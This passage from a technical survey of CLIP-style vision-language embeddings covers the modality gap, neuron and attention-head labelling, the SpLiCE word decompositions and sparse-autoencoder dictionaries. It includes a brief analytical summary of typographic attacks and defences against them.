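The gap severely harms mixed search. In the invented example, a search using the dog caption returns the boat and cake captions before the dog photo. In a larger set of 48 tests, Sharma and Saxena's average score was 0.0002 with the original embeddings, 0.216 after deleting the direction and 0.242 after subtracting the averages. Deleting the second-largest direction instead gave only 0.0013. The original score is near zero partly because the scoring rule counts only partners from the other modality as correct, so a caption query gets no credit for finding another caption of the same scene. On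 a separate benchmark whose documents can contain text, images or both, the corresponding scores were 0.454, 0.661 and 0.689.

Sharma and Saxena also tested their theory on a model they had not used to develop it. They correctly predicted the sign of 10 of the 12 effects, but the exact order of the four changes in only one of the three tasks. Their theory therefore predicts whether a change will help more reliably than it predicts how much the change will help.

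The gap can also spoil clustering. The dog photo in the example is 1.6 away from its caption but only 1.04 from the boat photo, so a clustering program would probably group the items by modality. Grassucci and colleagues added two terms to the training loss, one that pulls true pairs together and one that spreads the midpoints of the pairs across the space. Clustering improved by several points, while retrieval stayed the same or improved slightly.

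### Shifting one modality towards the other

Chowers and colleagues claim that closing the gap can make a model more robust without changing its accuracy. They avoid the losses in the table by shifting every caption by only the part of the gap vector that is perpendicular to all variation among the captions. This changes a photo's squared distance to every caption by the same amount, so each photo keeps its nearest caption.

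Closing the gap helps when the caption vectors contain small errors. In the invented example, it reduces the dog photo's distance to its own caption from 1.6 to 0, and to the boat caption from 1.91 to 1.04. Small random errors in the caption vectors then disturb the comparison less than half as much as before. In tests on pretrained models, closing the gap made answers more stable under random noise and rounding of the vectors, and did not change accuracy on clean data. It also raised accuracy when Chowers and colleagues reworded the answer options in a visual question-answering test, even though rewording breaks the assumptions of their theorem.

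The method closes little of the gap when the perpendicular part of the vector is small. Chowers and colleagues offer a looser version that closes more but loses some accuracy. A much cruder method is to delete the coordinates that differ most between images and texts. When Schrodi and colleagues tried this, performance fell sharply and only partly recovered as they deleted more.

### Retraining without a gap

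Mager and colleagues tried to prevent the gap with a training loss called xNCE. It swaps some of the image and text vectors within a batch, so that the wrong answers include items of the same modality. Moving the modalities apart then no longer pays. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs:

| Training | Distance between averages | Probe for modality | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
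|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, low temperature | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, temperature 0.7 | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Raising the temperature closes the gap but ruins classification by caption. Swapping 1% of the vectors closes most of the gap and improves classification, but swapping more makes classification worse. The model with the smallest gap is therefore not the best, and the improvement may come from something else that the new loss changes. The xNCE models also started at a temperature of 0.02 instead of 0.01.

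A linear probe for the objects in an image reached an average precision of 70.5% with the high-temperature model, compared with 18.2% with standard training. Objects can therefore be easy to decode from an embedding space that is poor at matching images with captions.

### Which distances reflect meaning

The safest comparison is to rank captions for one photo, or photos for one caption. The candidates are then all of the same type, so the gap affects their scores almost equally. The effect is not exactly equal because of the class bias that Sharma and Saxena found.

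A single cosine similarity is much harder to interpret. In the invented example, a perfect match scores −0.28, while two mismatched photographs score 0.46. Yi and colleagues found that similarities in CLIP are also generally higher within a modality than across modalities. A threshold such as "above 0.4 means related" therefore cannot apply to both kinds of comparison, and an item's nearest neighbours in a mixed collection of images and text may share little with it except modality.

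Neighbours within one modality are a better guide to meaning, but they may not be neighbours in the other. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the image embeddings and, separately, the text embeddings for each class, then compared how the neighbouring classes ranked in each modality. For CLIP on ten classes, about 34% of pairs were in a different order in the two rankings. With 100 classes the figure was around 50%, which is what two random rankings would give. This measure counts a swap between the 70th and 71st neighbours as much as one between the first and second, so the closest neighbours may agree better than it suggests. Even so, if "wolf" is near "dog" among the text embeddings, that is weak evidence that their image embeddings are close.

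Subtracting each modality's average before comparing embeddings removes the most obvious difference between the modalities, but not every difference. After Sharma and Saxena did this, the two modalities' distributions could still be distinguished in 21 of 23 cases.

Two-dimensional plots need similar care because the choice of dimensions can make the gap appear or vanish. In the invented example, dropping the third coordinate puts each photo exactly on top of its caption, while a side view shows the photos and captions in two separate rows. Schrodi and colleagues found that two coordinates were enough to separate real image and text embeddings perfectly, although most coordinates had similar averages for both. Principal component analysis plots embeddings along the directions of greatest variation. The first axis tends to capture the gap, which leaves only the second to show differences in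 meaning.

Many papers on the gap plot the embeddings with UMAP, which tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours. If a photo's neighbours are mostly other photos, UMAP will usually show two separate clusters, but the distance between them doesn't measure the size of the gap. An overlapping plot doesn't prove that the modalities have merged either, since reducing the embeddings to two dimensions may remove a difference that exists in the original space. A probe on held-out pairs can check for a remaining linear difference, and a retrieval test can check whether matching items are close together.

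## Reading neurons and embeddings with words

CLIP places words and images in one space, so a researcher can describe an image vector by finding words whose vectors resemble it. The same comparison works for part of an image vector, such as the contribution of a single attention head. This is much faster than labelling thousands of images by hand, but the description depends on which words the researcher tries and how well CLIP's text encoder represents them.

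### Neurons for people and ideas

In 2005 neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP. One neuron in CLIP's image encoder responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider".

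Goh and colleagues examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in three ways. They searched a dataset for the images that activated each neuron most, optimized artificial images to raise its activation, and rendered English words as images to see which ones affected it. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable (95% interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Some of the polysemantic neurons seem to respond to different things because their names are spelled similarly, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

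Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can make it seem more selective than it is. Goh and colleagues therefore labelled about 650 images from the whole range of activations of a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while pictures of people who worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly. The researchers note that this kind of test measures precision but not recall, so it doesn't show how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

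Many things that CLIP recognizes have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's companion article, *multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP could often tell that a photo came from San Francisco, yet the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP encoded this information as a direction, or some more complicated shape, in its activation space.

### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds both to a thing and to its name, writing the name on a picture might fool the model. Goh and colleagues pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier built on CLIP switched to the intended class:

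| Pasted text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

They found "shark" by trying short class names, but the other three came from inspecting neurons. The piggy-bank neuron, for example, also responded to "price" and "cheap". Reading the neurons therefore helped them find specific mistakes the model makes, which is good evidence for the readings. It is weaker evidence that those particular neurons cause the mistakes, because a pasted word also affects the activity of many other neurons.

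*Dyslexify* (2025) looked for the source of the problem inside the network by training linear probes on every layer of several CLIP models. It found that the pasted word abruptly becomes readable in the second half of the image encoder. The attention layers add this information, while the fully connected layers between them remove or obscure it.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, separated heads that mostly process writing from heads that mostly process objects, without text labels. They measured the similarity of the images that activate a head's features, since images that share only a printed word look very different. They also measured how much those features depend on the patches that contain writing. Across five versions of CLIP, turning the writing heads' attention away from the image patches improved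 accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

### Labelling attention heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used CLIP's text encoder to describe individual heads. Their method relies on the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total. Leaving aside some normalisation, the image vector is a sum:

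$$M(I) = c_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(I) + \sum_{l} m_l(I)$$

Here c₀ is a constant starting term, c_{l,h} is the contribution of head h in layer l, and m_l is the contribution of that layer's fully connected block. After CLIP's final projection, every term is a vector in the shared space, so it can be compared with text. The method has four steps:

1. Replace a term with its average over many images, so that it no longer depends on the picture, and measure the loss of accuracy. For a large CLIP model, doing this to all the fully connected blocks lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Only the last four attention layers, with 64 heads in total, mattered much.
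2. Record one head's contribution for a large set of images.
3. From a pool of 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT, choose the one along whose direction these contributions vary most.
4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then choose again, up to 60 times.

For one head, this algorithm (TextSpan) chose "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which suggests that the head responds to shape. The descriptions for other heads were mostly about colours, places or the number of objects. Many heads had no clear theme, perhaps because the pool lacked the right descriptions or because some heads only make sense together.

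Gandelsman and colleagues then kept only the part of each head's contribution that its 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy was still 72.77%. But each head in this model outputs only 64 numbers before they enter the larger space, so any 60 independent directions within the head's output range would cover most of it, whatever their labels. The comparison with other sets is stronger evidence for the descriptions: ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than common words or random directions at every set size from 10 to 60.

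They also tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds on land or water backgrounds to mislead classifiers. Averaging out the heads they had labelled as responding to location raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.7% to 72.9%. When they averaged out ten randomly chosen heads instead, the best of five attempts reached 57.7%. The labels were evidently useful for choosing heads, although in an even larger model the same procedure raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

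The first step counts only direct contributions to the output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) traced how neurons in the fully connected blocks affect the output indirectly, through later attention heads. Neurons in the late blocks did have such effects, although each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. The blocks that seemed almost dispensable therefore do contribute to the output through the heads.

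TextSpan also leaves people to decide what a head's descriptions have in common. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) proposes a score for how well those descriptions agree with a single label. *Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that a matching keyword is not enough to label a head. It trained a detector of industrial defects to weight CLIP's heads, and the detector gave low weight to heads whose descriptions included "inspection" because their other descriptions were unrelated to inspection.

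*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea beyond CLIP. It labels heads in generative language and vision-language models, using the vectors of the model's own output vocabulary as the descriptions.

### SpLiCE: an embedding as a sum of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes the final image vector instead of the attention heads that produce it. Its vocabulary is the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M captions, after removing near-duplicates.

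They first have to correct for the modality gap. Cosine similarities averaged about 0.3 within each modality but close to zero between images and text, so adding up word vectors could not come close to an image vector. SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from the image and the average word vector from each word, then rescales the results to length 1. If z is the corrected image vector and the columns of C are the corrected word vectors, it solves

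$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the total weight on words, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues recommend setting λ so that about 10 to 30 words remain. They rule out negative weights because few words have a meaningful opposite. For example, it isn't clear what "minus tiger" would describe.

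Suppose a photo of a dog on a beach has the corrected vector (0.8, 0.6). The vocabulary contains "dog" at (1, 0), "beach" at (0, 1) and "cake" at (0.6, −0.8). With λ = 0.2, "dog" gets its similarity to the photo minus λ, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. "Beach" gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and "cake" gets zero. The table also shows what happens with two other vocabularies, where "fetch" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "wolf" at (0.96, −0.28):

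| Vocabulary | Decomposition | Cosine similarity to the photo |
|---|---|---|
| dog, beach, cake | 0.6 dog + 0.4 beach | 0.998 |
| dog, beach, cake, fetch | 0.8 fetch | 1.000 |
| wolf, beach, cake | 0.56 wolf + 0.56 beach | 1.000 |

The photo and its vector are the same in all three rows. Adding "fetch" to the vocabulary removes "dog" and "beach" from the explanation, and a vocabulary without "dog" gives "wolf" and "beach". The correct description has the worst reconstruction, so a good fit does not guarantee the right words. Such coincidences happen easily in two dimensions, but they can also occur with 15,000 words in 512 dimensions.

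With 20 to 35 words per image, Bhalla and colleagues report these accuracies for classifying images by comparing them with class names:

| Dataset | Original CLIP vectors | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

On ImageNet, SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% accuracy when it could use 512 words, but 512 words require as many weights as the original vector has numbers. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, reran SpLiCE on ImageNet with a different CLIP baseline and got 42.91%, compared with 61.92% for the original vectors. How much accuracy the words preserve depends on the task.

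### What the words leave out

ImageNet is difficult partly because many of its classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that can't be named with one or two common words. Accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary, and they point out that users can add whatever terms they need. Adding terms works for a known list of birds, but it doesn't help someone using the method to find out what CLIP has learned.

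SpLiCE's reconstructions were also often no closer to the original vectors than reconstructions from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic "noise", which would explain why classification still works. But Peirone and colleagues found that SpLiCE ranked a correct caption first for only 36.43% of the photos in Flickr30k, compared with 67.17% for the original vectors, so at least some of the missing part helps to match photos with captions.

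A list of words also cannot show how things relate. "Orange, blue, square, triangle" fits an orange square next to a blue triangle as well as a blue square next to an orange triangle. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP has the same weakness when it compares images with text, but not within one modality. An image vector can therefore contain information about which colour belongs to which shape, even if comparing the vector with text does not reveal it. Negation is also poorly captured. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, the vectors for a concept and for "not" that concept had an average similarity of 0.61, even after centring.

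One alternative is to find directions first and name them later. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, warn that even noise can produce concepts that look interpretable, so they first test whether the image vectors have any preferred directions. They find such directions for real photographs but not for images of random noise. They then rotate the main directions of variation until each image depends strongly on only a few, and look for descriptions that match the rotated directions. Sparse autoencoders also learn directions before anyone names them.

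The words that most activate a feature can still suggest the wrong name for it. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) searched 98,619 words for those that most activated each learned feature. One feature responded to images of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly names of cities, so someone who saw only the words might have called it "cities".

### Correcting the offset

Subtracting averages could remove meaning along with the modality. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These terms describe photographs in general, which supports subtracting the average for ordinary photos.

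But they calculated that average from COCO photographs. If a hospital subtracted it from the vectors of chest X-rays, the features all X-rays share would remain and might fill the decompositions with words like "radiology". Subtracting the average X-ray would remove those features, along with any finding that most of the patients shared. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calculates a separate image average for each dataset, so the same picture could get different words in different datasets.

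Peirone and colleagues argue that the two modalities differ in more than their averages, and that exact reconstruction from words is the wrong goal. Their method, GRACE, measures an image's similarity to each word, uses a small network to suppress irrelevant words, and adds up the remaining word vectors after a learned rotation. GRACE is trained so that these sums preserve the similarities between images. On ImageNet it reached 48.04% accuracy, about five points more than SpLiCE but well below CLIP. But GRACE had trained on ImageNet and used words from ImageNet captions, so some of its advantage over SpLiCE may come from the data.

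### When a word fits but is not the reason

SpLiCE decomposed CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's monarch butterfly photos into words that included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the photos that Bhalla and colleagues checked contained purple flowers. The words describe the photos well, but they do not show that CLIP uses the flowers to recognize the butterfly.

Kimonos are harder to interpret, because "doll" was among their top seven concepts although every photo showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues see this as a bias in CLIP or its training captions. But "doll" could also stand in for something the vocabulary lacks, as with the wolf on the beach. The decomposition alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether "pizza" came from food or from a sign, since SpLiCE also picks up words written in the image.

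Bhalla and colleagues' main reply is that the words can be tested. When they set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photos of faces, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender only fell from 97% to 96%. This shows that the weights carry mostly the information their names suggest. The test edits SpLiCE's reconstruction, so it doesn't show what the original classifier relied on. Someone who uses the reconstruction in place of CLIP's vector knows exactly which words the classifier receives, but loses some accuracy and still doesn't know how the encoder derived "glasses" from the pixels.

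*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) introduces TEXTER, a method that aims to get closer to the cause of a model's decision. TEXTER creates an image that emphasizes the features behind the decision, then finds text for that image. Its explanations scored higher than random ones and descriptions of the original photo. However, the scores measured how well each text matched the images TEXTER had created, which gave TEXTER an advantage.

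A text label alone shows only that a vector is closer to one description than to the others on the list. It is better evidence about the model when researchers use it to make a successful prediction, as they did with the piggy-bank neuron for dollar signs and the location heads for Waterbirds. Researchers don't always test labels this way. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026), for example, uses SpLiCE's method to compare text embeddings before and after prompt training, but doesn't intervene on the model to test whether the words it finds affect the model's answers.

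## Sparse dictionaries of the shared space

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the embeddings, whereas SpLiCE starts from a list of words. Each learned direction is called an atom, and together the atoms form a dictionary. The result does not depend on a vocabulary that may lack the right word, but a photo of a dog and the caption "a dog" may activate different atoms. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the embeddings or the dictionaries cause it.

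### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on another model's stored embeddings. It processes an embedding x in four steps:

1. Subtract a learned constant vector b₀.
2. Multiply the result by an encoder matrix, which gives one score per atom, and add a learned constant to each score.
3. Set most of the scores to zero. The list of remaining activations, z, is the sparse code.
4. Multiply each atom's direction by its activation, add up the results, and add b₀ back.

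In symbols:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x-b_0)+b\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_0$$

The columns of W_dec are the atoms, and there are usually several times as many of them as the embedding has dimensions. The function σ carries out the third step. In the basic version it sets negative scores to zero, and training minimizes

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

As in SpLiCE's objective, the second term penalizes the sum of the activations, which drives most of them to zero. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) note in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that it also shrinks the remaining activations. The Top-K version avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K highest scores. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so a complicated picture can use more atoms than a simple one.

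The loss does not require an atom to represent a single concept. In the language model Qwen2.5-VL, Liao and colleagues found an atom for a park bench that was also active on patches of grass. They scored each atom by the similarity of the inputs that activate it. At layer 15, the average score was 0.869 for text but 0.492 for images.

### Two dictionaries that fit equally well

The loss does not require an atom to cover both modalities either. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, with the first for dogs, the second for boats and the third for the modality. The dog photo is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and its caption is (0.8, 0, −0.6). The boat photo is (0, 0.8, 0.6) and its caption is (0, 0.8, −0.6). Two dictionaries of four atoms each reconstruct all of these embeddings exactly:

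| | Shared dictionary | Split dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | dog, boat, photo, caption | dog photo, dog caption, boat photo, boat caption |
| Code for the dog photo | 0.8 dog + 0.6 photo | 1.0 dog photo |
| Code for the dog caption | 0.8 dog + 0.6 caption | 1.0 dog caption |
| Active atoms per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Atoms needed for 1,000 subjects | 1,002 | 2,000 |

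The split dictionary is sparser, so its penalty in the loss is lower, but the shared dictionary needs far fewer atoms once there are many subjects. For the same embeddings, the outcome of training can therefore depend on how many atoms the researcher provides and how many may be active at once.

A dictionary has a modality split when one concept activates different atoms in images and in text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, prove that when matching embeddings are positively similar, any split dictionary can be replaced by one that gives matching pairs overlapping codes. If the split dictionary describes each embedding with K atoms, the replacement uses at most K + 1. However, the theorem allows the replacement to add one atom for every pair in the data, so the new atoms could represent single photo–caption pairs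 instead of general concepts.

### Almost every atom serves one modality

In practice, ordinary SAEs mostly learn split dictionaries. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photos and captions from each of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). They gave every atom a modality score:

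$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

An atom active only for images scores 1, one active only for text scores 0, and one equally active for both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. This pattern was stronger when each atom was weighted by its average activation, which Papadimitriou and colleagues call energy.

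The text embeddings may still contain an atom's concept when the atom has a score of 1. Suppose an atom's value in the encoder is 0.7 for dog photos and 0.5 for dog captions, and an atom usually needs 0.6 to be among the highest. The atom is then active only for photos, although the captions contain most of the same signal. Papadimitriou and colleagues offer this explanation for why many atoms' directions, when used as classifiers, separated images from text little better than chance, even though those atoms were active almost entirely for one modality.

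If the atoms are split, something else has to connect a photo with its caption. For each pair of atoms, the bridge score multiplies two quantities:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\cdot\langle d_i,d_j\rangle$$

The bridge score of two atoms is the average product of their activations on matching photos and captions, multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions. In the split dictionary above, if half of the pairs show dogs, the "dog photo" and "dog caption" atoms have a bridge score of 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. "Dog photo" and "boat caption" are never active on the same pair, so their score is zero.

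On real embeddings, high bridge scores often connected one visual atom to a group of text atoms. A surfboard atom, for instance, was linked to several kinds of description. These links help people explore a dictionary, but they are weak evidence that two atoms mean the same thing, because surfboards and waves appear together in photos and captions, and the score's first factor also grows with how often and how strongly the atoms are active.

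### Which atoms return after retraining

An explanation in terms of atoms is of little use if another training run gives different atoms. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random seeds. To measure stability, they paired the atoms of two runs so that the total similarity was as high as possible, then averaged the similarity over pairs. The average was 0.16 for all 4,096 atoms, but 0.92 for the 512 atoms with the most energy in each run.

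Those 512 atoms account for about 99% of all activation, so most of what the dictionary does is reproducible. The other 3,584 atoms show almost no agreement. Their similarity can average no more than about 0.05, since the overall average is only 0.16.

The stable atoms also stayed similar when the researchers varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image. They represent common things such as "red" or "two women". Some of the unstable atoms also looked meaningful, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. This instability limits the use of SAEs in medicine, because the atom for a rare disease would probably change from run to run.

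### The Iso-Energy penalty

Dhimoïla and colleagues blame much of the split on the way researchers train dictionaries. They start from the assumption, mentioned earlier, that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and text (Iso-Energy). To favour such atoms, they add a term to the loss that rewards matching photos and captions for having similar codes:

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\cdot\text{average cosine similarity of matching codes}$$

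In the example, the shared codes for the dog photo and its caption have a cosine similarity of 0.64, while the split codes have a similarity of zero. If two atoms may be active, both dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings perfectly, so even a tiny weight β favours the shared one. This fits the chosen weight of about 0.0001. In tests on CLIP, smaller weights had almost no effect, and weights above 0.001 produced useless atoms that were active for every input.

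The penalty is stricter than the assumption. An atom that responds to dogs in photos and boats in captions could have equal energy in both modalities, but it would not make the codes of matching photos and captions more similar.

Their encoder also differs from Top-K in that it uses matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best fits the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what remains. For the dog photo, it would first pick "dog", leaving (0, 0, 0.6), and then "photo".

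They first tested the penalty on synthetic embeddings with known atoms and CLIP-like similarities. The matching accuracy is the average cosine similarity between an atom's true activations and those of the learned atom paired with it:

| Synthetic data | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts have the same direction in both modalities | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Directions differ between the modalities | 0.83 | 0.81 |

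As with SpLiCE, a good fit did not guarantee the right answer, since reconstruction was nearly perfect in every case. In the second row, the penalty did not create shared atoms where none existed, which is reassuring. In the first row, the penalty helped a great deal, although 0.52 is still far from full recovery.

They then trained dictionaries on a million LAION pairs for each of six models. With the penalty, most atoms were bimodal, while a few unimodal atoms had very high energy. These high-energy atoms were nearly identical within a modality, with cosine similarities above 0.9, and no two were ever active on the same input. In effect, they added an almost constant offset to every image or every text, like the "photo" and "caption" atoms in the example. Weaker unimodal atoms responded to badly cropped pictures, logos or news text.

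Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that bimodal atoms carry the entire alignment between images and text, but their own measure is less clear-cut. It is the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal atom, divided by the total for pairs of unimodal atoms. For CLIP, the penalty raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.23, but unimodal pairs still had 19% of the total score. For SigLIP2, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 1.48, and unimodal pairs still had about 40%.

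A second difficulty is that the ratio depends on the type of SAE as well as on the penalty. For CLIP it was:

| | 8 atoms per dimension, about 20 active | 64 atoms per dimension, about 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no penalty | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit, no penalty | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with penalty | 4.23 | 2.69 |

With the larger dictionary, BatchTopK without the penalty does as well on this measure as matching pursuit with the penalty. The split that the penalty repairs seems to come partly from using matching pursuit with a small dictionary.

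### Deleting the unimodal atoms

If unimodal atoms only record the modality, deleting them should close the gap without making matching worse. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed them from each code and rebuilt the embeddings from the bimodal atoms. The table shows how often the right partner came first among 256 candidates, averaged over both directions, and how often a classifier based on class names was right:

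| | Original embedding | Rebuilt from all atoms | Rebuilt from bimodal atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION pairs | 97% | 88.2% | 76.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, COCO pairs | 71% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet classes | 60% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION pairs | 98% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, COCO pairs | 81% | 67.8% | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet classes | 72% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

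For the large OpenCLIP model, the deletion is nearly harmless, as reported. For the smaller CLIP model, it lowers matching accuracy by 10 to 12 points, so some of the "unimodal" atoms must help match photos with captions. The difference between the first two columns is often larger than the effect of the deletion. A dictionary that loses 25 points of ImageNet accuracy before any deletion omits much of the information CLIP encodes.

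Deleting the unimodal atoms shrank the gap. For CLIP on LAION, the distance between the average image and text embeddings fell from 0.72 to 0.04. Subtracting each modality's average also shrinks this distance, and it kept matching accuracy at 89.8%, but captions could still be identified with 99% accuracy by their distance from the nearest images. After the deletion, the accuracy of identifying captions this way fell to 63%, where chance is 50%. The unimodal atoms therefore explain most but not quite all of the gap in this model, including parts that a difference in averages misses.

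The same split between atoms can make edits to embeddings cleaner. To search for a sapphire, one can add the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photo, but this also adds a text offset that image embeddings don't have. Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the bimodal part of the text embedding. On FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photos with descriptions of desired changes, this barely improved the search (from 0.787 to 0.798 for SigLIP2), but it made the edited vectors much more like real image embeddings. A classifier could tell the two apart with 61% accuracy, down from 99% when the full text embedding was added.

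### One concept, two directions

Lee and colleagues think that forcing a concept onto one atom can distort it, because its direction may differ between images and text. They trained one dictionary on COCO images and another on the captions, then looked for image and text atoms that were active on the same image-caption pairs. An image atom and a text atom for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42. For two policemen atoms, the distance was 0.50. Across four families of models, pairs of atoms with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but even above a correlation of 0.8 the typical distance was clearly greater than zero.

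They then worked out what it costs to merge two such directions. The best single atom lies halfway between them. If their cosine similarity is ρ, this atom captures (1 + ρ)/2 of the squared strength of each, and the rest is lost:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \frac{1-0.58}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 0.21\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

Merging the baseball atoms therefore loses 21% of the feature's mean squared strength in each modality. In this model, an Iso-Energy term makes one atom the best solution instead of two only if the term's weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.53 for baseball.

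That is thousands of times the weight that Dhimoïla and colleagues used. The two losses have different scales, but the contrast probably arises mainly because the theory allows only one active atom per input. In the invented example, merging "dog photo" and "dog caption" into one atom loses 36% of the squared strength. Allowing a second active atom for the modality reduces the loss to zero. The trade-off exists when codes must be extremely sparse, but a dictionary with 20 or 32 active atoms might avoid it.

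Lee and colleagues prove that when a dictionary has too few atoms for all the directions, the best solution groups directions mainly by how close they are, not by what they mean. In the example, a dictionary with only two atoms, one active at a time, would end up with one atom for photos and one for captions, because the dog photo is closer to the boat photo (0.36) than to its own caption (0.28).

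In tests on synthetic data, a shared dictionary merged image and text directions that were close but not identical, which made it worse at recovering them. It did better than two separate dictionaries when the directions were the same.

### Retrieval with sparse codes

The remedy keeps the two dictionaries separate and links them afterwards. It computes the correlation between every image atom and every text atom on the training pairs, then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, without changing the atoms' directions.

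For comparison they also tested the group-sparse loss from Kaushik and colleagues, which adds up √(z² + w²) over the atoms, where z and w are an atom's activations on the image and on its caption. Two activations of 1 cost 1.41 if they fall on the same atom and 2 if they fall on different ones, so the loss encourages sharing. All the dictionaries used embeddings of 2.8 million captioned images from CLIP ViT-B/32, with 32 active atoms. The first column gives the reconstruction error on COCO:

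| Dictionary | Error | Right caption ranked first | Right photo ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two separate, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

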